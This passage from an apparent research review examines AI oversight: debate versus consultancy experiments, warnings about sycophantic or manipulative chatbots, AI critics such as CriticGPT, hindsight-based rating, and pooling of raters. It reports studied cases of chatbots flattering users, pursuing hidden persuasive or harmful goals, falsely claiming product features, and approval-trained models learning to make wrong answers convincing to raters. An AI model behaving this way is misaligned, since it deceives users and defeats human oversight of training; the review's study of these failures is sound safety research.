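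### What the second argument adds

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, compares the two directly and sees each side attack the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated the effects of these differences on the same kind of story question. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

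| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate readings whose results are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, with replies | 77% |

Double consultancy, which has no rebuttal, accounts for seven of the nine points of accuracy between single consultancy and debate. The other two points may not be due to rebuttal either, because the debate models were trained to debate, while the double consultancy models were trained to persuade alone. The judge was also as accurate when each debater had one turn, and so could not reply, as when each had two. Either the models rebutted badly or the judge made little use of their rebuttals.

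This fits the experiments with human advisers, where people largely ignored an adviser with a conflict of interest once they could cheaply consult an expert. Having something to compare the advice with helped them.

Arnesen and colleagues also had to deal with incentive neglect in their judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Before retraining, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. The researchers retrained it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies, which made its probabilities much better calibrated. It then agreed with the fully trained consultant about half the time, roughly as it should, but it still couldn't tell when the consultant was wrong, and single consultancy remained the least accurate format.

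Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on the judge's reactions to its own debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Training consultants produced no clear gain in accuracy. The consultants seemed to quote less as training went on, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Their tricks worked less reliably on a different judge, GPT-4o, which suggests that they had partly learned the weaknesses of the judge they trained against.

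RLHF raters often compare two outputs. This task resembles double consultancy only when the outputs give different answers. If both make the same mistake, the comparison gives the rater no reason to suspect it.

### When the model picks its own answer

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed a format closer to ordinary use, in which the model chooses which answer to defend, instead of having a coin flip decide, and is trained to convince the judge of it. The model's choice carries information, but that information is about what will convince the judge.

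Arnesen and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what this could do. Let $p_A$ be the judge's probability for answer A after hearing the case for A, and $p_B$ the probability for B after hearing the case for B. Ensembled consultancy averages the two readings, so it picks A when

$$\tfrac12\big[p_A+(1-p_B)\big]>\tfrac12,\quad\text{that is, when } p_A>p_B.$$

A model trained to win approval that could predict the judge perfectly would use the same rule, because it would defend whichever answer it could make more convincing. With the arguments from that experiment, it would defend the right answer 72% of the time. A judge who always accepted its answer would also be right 72% of the time, which is better than in single consultancy, but would catch none of its wrong answers. Those wrong answers would come on the 28% of questions where the wrong case convinces the judge more than the right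 one. This calculation assumes that training for the new format wouldn't change the arguments, which it probably would.

Open consultancy can look safer than ordinary consultancy when measured by overall accuracy, but its errors can be harder for judges to catch. It is also closer to RLHF, where training doesn't correct the mistakes that raters miss.

Real models are usually right, which creates another difficulty. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge treats it as Michael and colleagues' judges treated human consultants, accepting 88% of right answers and rejecting 60% of wrong ones. The judge will be correct

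$$0.9\times0.88+0.1\times0.60=85\%$$

of the time, which is worse than accepting everything. With those rates, judging the arguments beats simple deference only if the model is right less than about 83% of the time. A judge who knew how accurate the model was would presumably reject fewer answers, but would then miss more of the errors.

In two studies reported in *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2026) told people that the model was usually but not always right. None of the formats they tested had an overall advantage, though in the first study, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong. In the second, people who researched a question online became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

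A format with no overall advantage could still be worth using for training. Developers who want to remove a model's errors need raters to notice them, and may accept that raters will also reject some correct answers. But those rejections also go into the training data, where they count against those answers. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier work that had found more optimistic results, and concluded that the human judges had probably known things the models didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

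### People who already have an opinion

Judges start with no opinion on questions about obscure stories. Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 because many people have strong opinions about it. Half of their judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical. The judges rated 121 claims as true or false before and after three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters. They could ask questions during the rounds.

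Rahman and colleagues report results separately for judges who began in agreement with the consultant and judges who didn't. Combining these gives the share of sessions in which the judge had the right answer:

| Judges' views and type of session | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, consultant right | 63% | 86% |
| Mainstream, consultant wrong | 64% | 29% |
| Sceptical, consultant right | 61% | 82% |
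| Sceptical, consultant wrong | 58% | 47% |
| Mainstream, debate | 64% | 71% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62% | 69% |

Across both groups, agreement with the consultant's position rose by 22 points when the consultant was right and by 23 points when it was wrong. The arguments made judges more likely to agree with whatever the consultant defended and hardly helped them tell true claims from false ones. By the end, judges agreed with the consultant in 73% of sessions, up from 50% at the start, although the consultant was right in only 49%.

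These verdicts may still have been rational, because the consultant was right 56% of the time when judges agreed with it. The judges' confidence is harder to justify. Their Brier score, which is the average squared error of their probabilities, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Lower is better, so after consultancy they would have done better by always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

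In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges changed their minds in 60% of the sessions in which the consultant opposed their first answer. Consultants arguing for a wrong answer talked judges out of a right one about half the time. This seems at odds with the paper's claim that disagreement with a consultant "frequently triggers resistance".

The sceptical group resisted wrong consultants much better than the mainstream group, and followed right ones almost as often. A habit of distrusting official-sounding claims may have protected them. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the two groups' views differed in ways that could have made some false claims look less plausible to the sceptics.

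Debate helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their answer. Among judges with low initial confidence, 12% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 41% after consultancy. Judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it at about the same rate in both formats.

### The 2026 comparison of human and AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested weaker beliefs that still interfered with judging. Each judge first chose between two general statements, such as that someone has or has not developed supersonic aircraft that fly reliably. The judge then answered a narrower question on the same subject before and after reading the AI's arguments. About half started with the false general belief.

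Consultancy left judges' accuracy almost unchanged, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The scale runs from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a score of 73 doesn't mean that judges expected to be right 73% of the time. In debates, 21% of judges moved from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4% moved the other way. In consultancy, about as many judges moved to the wrong answer as to the right one.

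The difference in accuracy between the formats is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The debate group improved significantly, from 41% to 58%, but it started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely anyway. Chance could also explain the difference between the two groups' final accuracies, 58% and 49% ($p\approx0.24$ in a simple test). Another 232 judges read debates before discussing them in groups. When they are included, the debate judges' gain looks real but modest, with accuracy rising from 48% to 59% across 324 judges.

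Prior beliefs also persisted after the debates. Judges with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy on the narrower question, which was still worse than chance. Judges with the true belief improved from 62% to 70%.

Judges in this study were much less accurate after debates than Khan and colleagues' judges, who reached 88%. One possible reason is that those judges had verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues took the quotations away from an AI judge, its accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. An opponent can call a claim false, but the judge still needs a way to tell which debater is lying.

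AI judges often stand in for people, so Carro and colleagues tested several of them too. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72% to 48%. Some of these models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve. These results are a reason not to assume that people and AI judges will react to debate in the same way.

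Combining several people's verdicts helped more than letting them talk to each other. Carro and colleagues put judges of the same debate into groups of three after the fact and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. Discussion in chat rooms produced no measurable gain. Khan and colleagues also found that combining verdicts raised human accuracy, to as much as 98% in debates. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a mistake most judges share. With an AI judge, combining repeated verdicts slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy.

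### Can an opponent do the discounting for the judge?

The case for debate is that opposed incentives can partly make up for the judge's difficulty in discounting an adviser's claims. With a lone adviser, the judge has to guess how much to discount. In a debate, an opponent with equal knowledge gains by exposing a false claim, so a claim that survives deserves more trust. Michael and colleagues suggest this is why human debaters informed the judge better than consultants did while providing fewer quotations per round. Judges also needed fewer rounds with debaters, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 with consultants.

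General distrust of the model doesn't help a judge choose between two answers, because it applies equally to both. That is a problem in ordinary rating but an advantage in a debate, where both debaters deserve the same distrust and the judge doesn't have to know how much. If the debaters are copies of one model, they may also write about equally well, so giving too much weight to fluency and confidence does little harm. The choice then depends on what the judge managed to verify, and each debater's job is to make the other's claims easier to check.

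This argument fails if the wrong answer is easier to make convincing. Even when the two advisers are equally skilled, a simple false story can beat a complicated true one, particularly if it matches what the judge already believes. In 29% of the human debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. Judges in a debate therefore don't need to assess the advisers' motives, but they still have their other biases.

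Ambiguous questions are another difficulty. When Michael and colleagues asked debaters afterwards whether the official answer was correct, the debaters called it fully debatable for 10% of the questions. Judges in the experiment could guess what the question's author had meant, but a user who asks a chatbot for advice has no official answer to guess. The researchers worry that a debater could persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that works against the judge's own interests.

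Some arguments have flaws that nobody can point to in the time available. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, after work by Beth Barnes in 2020. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show which of many steps fails, so the false claim goes unrefuted. Michael and colleagues hope that judges would respond by reporting that they are unsure, but their own judges were overconfident at the top of the confidence scale, which makes that hard to rely on.

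The judge also has to let the opponent answer. A quarter of the mistakes in human debates came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. In 38% of the mistakes, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. These judges were trained and motivated, and they could continue for a small penalty. A rater with three minutes for each answer would have much less chance to use what an opponent found.

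## Do warnings about the AI change people's judgments?

Debate needs a second model and a judge with time to hear both sides. Warning people about the model and letting them discount its output themselves would be simpler. If people discount too little because they don't think about why the model wrote what it did, a one-sentence warning on the screen might be enough. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about a flattering chatbot. The warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had no reliable effect on what they concluded from talking to it.

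### A banner above a flattering chatbot

The 2,610 participants had each had a dispute with someone, for example over excluding a person or getting involved in someone else's business. They discussed it with a chatbot in a live chat of eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", so it took everyone's side. The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat:

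- One group had no banner.
- One banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A flattery warning identified the chatbot as AI and added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The last banner repeated the flattery warning and added that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows the effects of the two flattery warnings compared with no banner, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). By convention, 0.2 counts as small.

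| | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Rated quality of its responses | not significant | −0.14 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
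| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warning about harms changed perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, but only one is statistically significant.

The researchers decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. They would conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit is still possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

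Nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so we can't tell what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed.

Of these measures, rated quality is the closest to what an RLHF rater provides, so its fall matters most for training, but the effect is small. If you picked at random one person who saw the warning about harms and one who saw no banner, the person without the banner would give the higher rating about 54% of the time. Lower ratings would help training only if warned raters marked down flattering answers more than honest ones. This experiment can't show whether they would, because everyone rated a flattering chatbot.

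Still, a warning that fails to protect users could in principle improve training. A warned rater might score the flattery lower even if they leave the chat just as convinced that they were right.

### Labels that only identify the AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether telling users this makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label.

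People noticed the label (97.8% of those shown it remembered it), but it added nothing to what they already knew. Nearly everyone in the group without a label also realized they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of that group falsely remembered seeing a label.

In other research, people do miss such labels. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment with a short text about nutrition. The label made no meaningful difference to readers' ratings, but only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source.

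Flattery also seems to work on people who know that it comes from a machine. In another part of their sycophancy study, Cheng and colleagues told participants that a response came from either a person or an AI. According to The Decoder, knowing that it came from an AI didn't protect people's judgments. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research: disclosing that AI made something changed people's opinion of it more readily than it changed what they chose to read or share.

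### Warnings that reduced influence

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label together with the chatbot's instructions. These people could read which policy the chatbot would argue for, how it would try to persuade them, and that it was supposed to hide this goal. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

The researchers had presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so people without the instructions had good reason to suspect a stake in the outcome. They still moved by more than 12 points, which looks a lot like incentive neglect. But the instructions also contained new information, such as the order to conceal the goal, and it was reasonable to react to that.

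The warning that roughly halved attitude change in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was less specific, stating that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information". In their second experiment, some participants also learned which side their chatbot had to argue for. This made no clear difference. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, and the more specific one reduced it by 3.5.

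DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, used a warning to discredit a chatbot meant to correct people's mistakes. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that mainstream economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

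Before the chat, some Republican participants read that the model's training data had a left-wing skew, and some Democrats read that it had a right-wing one. A stronger warning added true details about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 with the shorter party warning and 0.86 with the stronger one, so the warnings made the chatbot 23% and 28% less persuasive. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger one. Telling another group that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, without mentioning a party, had no detectable effect.

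The largest reduction came from DISARM, an interface that marks manipulative replies during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

About half the participants used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupted them to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under any reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve.

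People without DISARM moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people who had it. People with DISARM also had much less trust in the chatbot's good intentions, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0 for people without it.

This is probably close to the best such an interface could do, because the chatbot had to plan any tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM's tags displayed that plan. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their automatic classifier rarely agreed with human annotators beyond chance, and the humans agreed only moderately with each other. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist.

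### Why some warnings work better than others

The table gives the difference between each study's warned and unwarned groups in standard deviations. Percentage reductions are a poor way to compare these studies because no study had a group that gave its opinion twice without talking to a chatbot. Smith and colleagues, for example, offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise the second time anyway. The studies calculated the standardized differences in slightly different ways, so the table ranks them only roughly.

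| What people learned | Study | Reduction in influence ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| The content is AI-generated | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0.00 |
| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 0.02 |
| The chatbot may flatter you | Ibrahim and colleagues | 0.08 |
| The chatbot may flatter you, and this is harmful | Ibrahim and colleagues | 0.09 |
| The model favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 0.18 |
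| The same, with details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 0.22 |
| The chatbot's instructions to persuade | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0.25 |
| Its tactics and motives, reply by reply | Smith and colleagues | 0.50 |

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The flattery warnings could have had an effect of up to about 0.2, as large as that of the shorter party warning, but their effect was clearly smaller than DISARM's.

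A better explanation for these results than how specific a warning is may be that people respond to a motive. Orchinik and Rand's general warning gave the AI a motive, and it worked about as well as their specific one. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice instead described a flaw that developers were trying to fix. Their results would also fit the idea that warnings need to be specific, but Orchinik and Rand's do not. The flattery warning was fairly specific about what the chatbot might do.

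Timing doesn't explain much, because warnings worked when shown before the conversation and, with DISARM, partway through it. People may have paid more attention to a separate screen or an interruption than to a banner above the chat. But attention isn't enough, since almost everyone remembered the "AI-generated" label and it had no effect.

Warnings may also work better when the chatbot seems to be an opponent. People who read the stronger party warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, rather than disengaging. A warning about flattery gives people no opponent to argue with. To act on it, they have to consider that they may have behaved badly, and Hagenbach and Saucet's receivers were least sceptical when doubt would reflect badly on them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and validated, and their warnings didn't change those feelings.

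One of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results complicates this explanation. Some of their participants already supported the policy the chatbot argued for, and the researchers found no sign that revealing the chatbot's instructions worked less well on these people. Perhaps people discount agreement more easily when it obviously serves a campaign than when it seems to be sympathy.

The subject matter could also explain the difference, because most of the successful warnings were about politics and the flattery warnings were about personal disputes. *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) helps separate these explanations because it studied flattery in political discussions. As Ibrahim and colleagues describe the results, warning labels didn't stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident, so flattery seems hard to discount in politics too.

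Even ideal reasoners might struggle to use a warning about flattery. Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated perfectly rational users in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, and PPC Land reports that warning them did not solve the problem. You can't tell from a general warning when a chatbot is wrongly agreeing with you, and if it sometimes disagrees, its agreement is still some evidence that you are right.

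### Less trust or better judgment?

A warning that reduces an AI's influence helps only when the AI is wrong. DISARM's chatbot always had a harmful goal, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's was meant to correct mistakes. Someone who ignored all chatbots would look well protected in the first study and badly misled in the second. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants also read that the model was biased against their own party. Both parties became harder to persuade, although the same model can hardly have been biased against both.

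Researchers can tell whether a warning improves people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity, in signal detection terms) only by giving them both kinds. Most of these studies didn't. Smith and colleagues had no honest chatbot for comparison, and the political studies mostly used questions without a correct answer. Orchinik and Rand found that general trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance. Their warning apparently didn't make people distrust AI in general, but this doesn't show that people doubted the wrong claims in particular.

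In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had 36 Estonian students in their last year of secondary school solve eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Before starting, 19 of the students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The others read only a general introduction.

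The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better judges. They accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Overall, students who read the longer text made the right choice 57% of the time, and the others did so 62.5% of the time.

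With so few students, the drop in overall accuracy could also be due to chance. But if Puppart and Aru had counted only the wrong suggestions, the text would have looked mildly helpful.

Other training has worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. They also cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who cut reliance on wrong advice by telling people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data, which gives people some idea of when to be suspicious.

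Longer training may teach people how to act on their suspicion. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested whether a two-hour workshop changed how pupils aged 13 to 15 used an AI to solve science problems. Of the 116 pupils, those who had attended were less likely to rely on the AI uncritically and more often rephrased their questions or asked follow-up questions.

### Advisers that work for somebody else

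A shop's chatbot is more like the coin-jar adviser than a general-purpose assistant is, because the shop earns more if customers follow certain advice. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to AI advisers from companies, hospitals and other organizations, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

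More targeted information seemed to work better. In one study, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. People also relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, whereas explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

The review is about mistakes, though, not the organization's interests. It mentions a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. A warning about errors could help passengers when a chatbot gets the airline's rules wrong, but it gives them no reason to suspect that the chatbot might be steering them towards more expensive tickets.

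Telling people where a model comes from may not make them think about its interests either. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model's supposed national origin did not affect how persuasive it was. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), by contrast, people relied less on a writing assistant after learning that an AI might have values of its own. As with the campaign chatbot, people seem to need help inferring what an AI might be trying to do from who made it.

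### What would a warning to raters say?

The participants in these experiments were users, students and survey respondents, not paid raters, and nobody trained a model on their answers. Most of the models flattered or persuaded because they were instructed to, not because they were trained to.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show people the chatbot's instructions, and Smith and colleagues could show them the AI's plan. A model trained for approval may have neither, since it can mislead people without any intent to. A truthful warning to raters would have to be something like "training may have made this model's wrong answers look more like its right ones". That is closer to the general notices about bias and error, which mostly had little effect, than to DISARM's tags.

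Paid raters have less pride at stake than users, and a developer can make sure they read the notice. But raters would see it repeatedly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to such disclosures.

DISARM's users disputed the chatbot's claims in 28% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 5%. Disputing claims is more useful for a rater who doubts the AI, because checking a claim can show which of two answers is wrong.

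## Which rating and training procedures rely less on the rater's scepticism?

A rater who can check a claim has less need to work out why the model made it. Researchers have tried giving raters better material, letting them judge later, and correcting their ratings before using them to train a model. Some of these procedures undo incentive neglect or stop it from mattering, while others give raters information that even a properly sceptical rater would lack.

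### Showing the evidence without the argument

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's output help raters and which mislead them. Raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main results come from the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

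Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided raters when the assistant's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% when the assistant was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

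Removing the assistant's argument leaves the rater with less to discount, but the assistant still chose the quotations. A model trained for approval could leave out quotations that weaken its case, and the rater would again have to judge what their absence meant. Jain and colleagues trained their assistant to check facts, not to persuade, so their experiment is about raters relying too much on an AI and provides little evidence about whether they neglect its incentives.

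The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Quotations no longer helped raters on the hard sentences, and seeing the assistant's full output and confidence made them do worse.

Letting raters look for evidence themselves may not be enough. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, this made people more confident even in wrong answers, and GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims gave them no overall advantage.

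### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one to imitate criticisms written by people. Raters then looked for flaws in summaries, some of which other people had written to be misleading. Raters who saw the critic's suggestions found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. The summary's author considered about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (71% and 73%), so the raters who saw suggestions weren't just accepting any complaint.

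OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe, learned from approval instead:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
2. The same contractors rated several critiques of the altered program.
3. OpenAI used these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.

A critic trained this way could in principle learn to write complaints that merely sound expert. The planted bugs limit that risk, since a contractor who planted a bug can tell whether a critique found it. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planted bugs, raters agreed with one another less and the critics performed much worse in automated tests.

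CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of the false reports and still caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone.

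The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Where it flagged a problem, a reviewer who read the critique agreed that the problem was serious in 24% of cases. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have given a low rating because the critique was persuasive.

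Critics mainly supply missing information. A specific complaint about one answer can affect how a rater compares it with another, whereas a general warning applies to both answers and cancels out. But the rater has to decide how far to trust the critic. McAleese and colleagues caution that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. They didn't train an assistant on the critic-assisted ratings, so it isn't known whether the better bug-finding would produce a better model.

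How much people like a critique may not show how much it helps. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which people liked one of three comparison critics best, but all three led to revisions of similar quality. Among those three, rewarding the best-liked critiques would have brought little or no improvement in the revisions.

One procedure has people critique an AI's critiques of its own answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with maths questions from China's university entrance exam. The AI answered 46.1% of them correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who critiqued its critiques were right 56.3% of the time. The last step added only three points, some of which may have come from having more material to read. In maths tasks with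 a larger model, people's confidence also rose from one level to the next, which would be a bad sign if the extra critiques were persuasive but wrong.

### Rating after the consequences

Raters of advice usually have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the outcome first. Let $s$ be the state of the world, $z$ what the user has in mind after the conversation, and $U$ how well things turn out for the user. An immediate rating estimates

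$$V_{\text{immediate}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],$$

where $b$ is the user's belief. The model's answer shapes $z$, so it can raise this value by making the user too optimistic. Hindsight replaces $b$ with a simulator, $P^W$, that doesn't see the conversation:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

The answer still affects what the user does, as it should, but it no longer affects the prediction of what happens next.

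In the main test, a simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about three products whose details only the chatbot could see. The customer bought something or left, and learned whether a purchase met the requirement before judging which of two such conversations was better. One chatbot was trained on these judgments, and a comparison chatbot was trained on judgments the customer made before finding out. When none of the products had 8K resolution, the comparison chatbot claimed that products did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

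A language model played the customer throughout training, but 200 people then tried the finished chatbots. In the table, true value is 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
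| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. The experiment can't show whether people neglected the chatbot's incentives or had no way to check the products. Rating after the outcome is known helps in either case, because the rater no longer has to predict it.

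A shop with a complete product list is much easier to simulate than the results of medical or legal advice. Liang and colleagues point out that a simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. But it could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well. Also, in the version they tested on people, those who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that wrongly put customers off a good product would not be corrected.

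### Pooling raters who make the same mistake

Combining verdicts helped the judges of AI debates, and it also helped Jain and colleagues' raters. In their first round, single ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 80.6%. But voting can't cancel the mistakes that most raters share, and those are the mistakes that remain after approval training.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Fifty contain ordinary mistakes, which each rater independently misses 20% of the time, and fifty contain convincing mistakes, which each rater misses 70% of the time.

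| Wrong answers approved | One rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes (of 50) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Convincing mistakes (of 50) | 35 | 42 | 49 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 49 |

A majority vote among raters filters out a model's ordinary mistakes but makes its convincing ones almost certain to pass. Training a model on the majority verdict would therefore reward it even more consistently for making its mistakes convincing.

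Averaging numerical ratings has a similar limit. If every rater shares a bias $b$ and adds independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ ratings has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose every rater overestimates a convincing answer by 20 points, as the 73% rater does, and also makes random errors of 15 points. The typical error (the square root of the expression above) is then 25 points for one rater and 20.2 for the average of 25 raters. Adding more raters would never bring it below 20. Recruiting people who find different things convincing could help, because their errors would overlap less.

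Giving more weight to confident raters has the same weakness. A natural weight is the logarithm of the odds a rater gives that the answer is correct. The 73% rater gets a weight of 0.98, while the correct belief of 53% would give 0.11, so this rater's vote counts almost nine times as much as it should. AISI lists confidence weighting, pooling and discussion among raters as open research questions.

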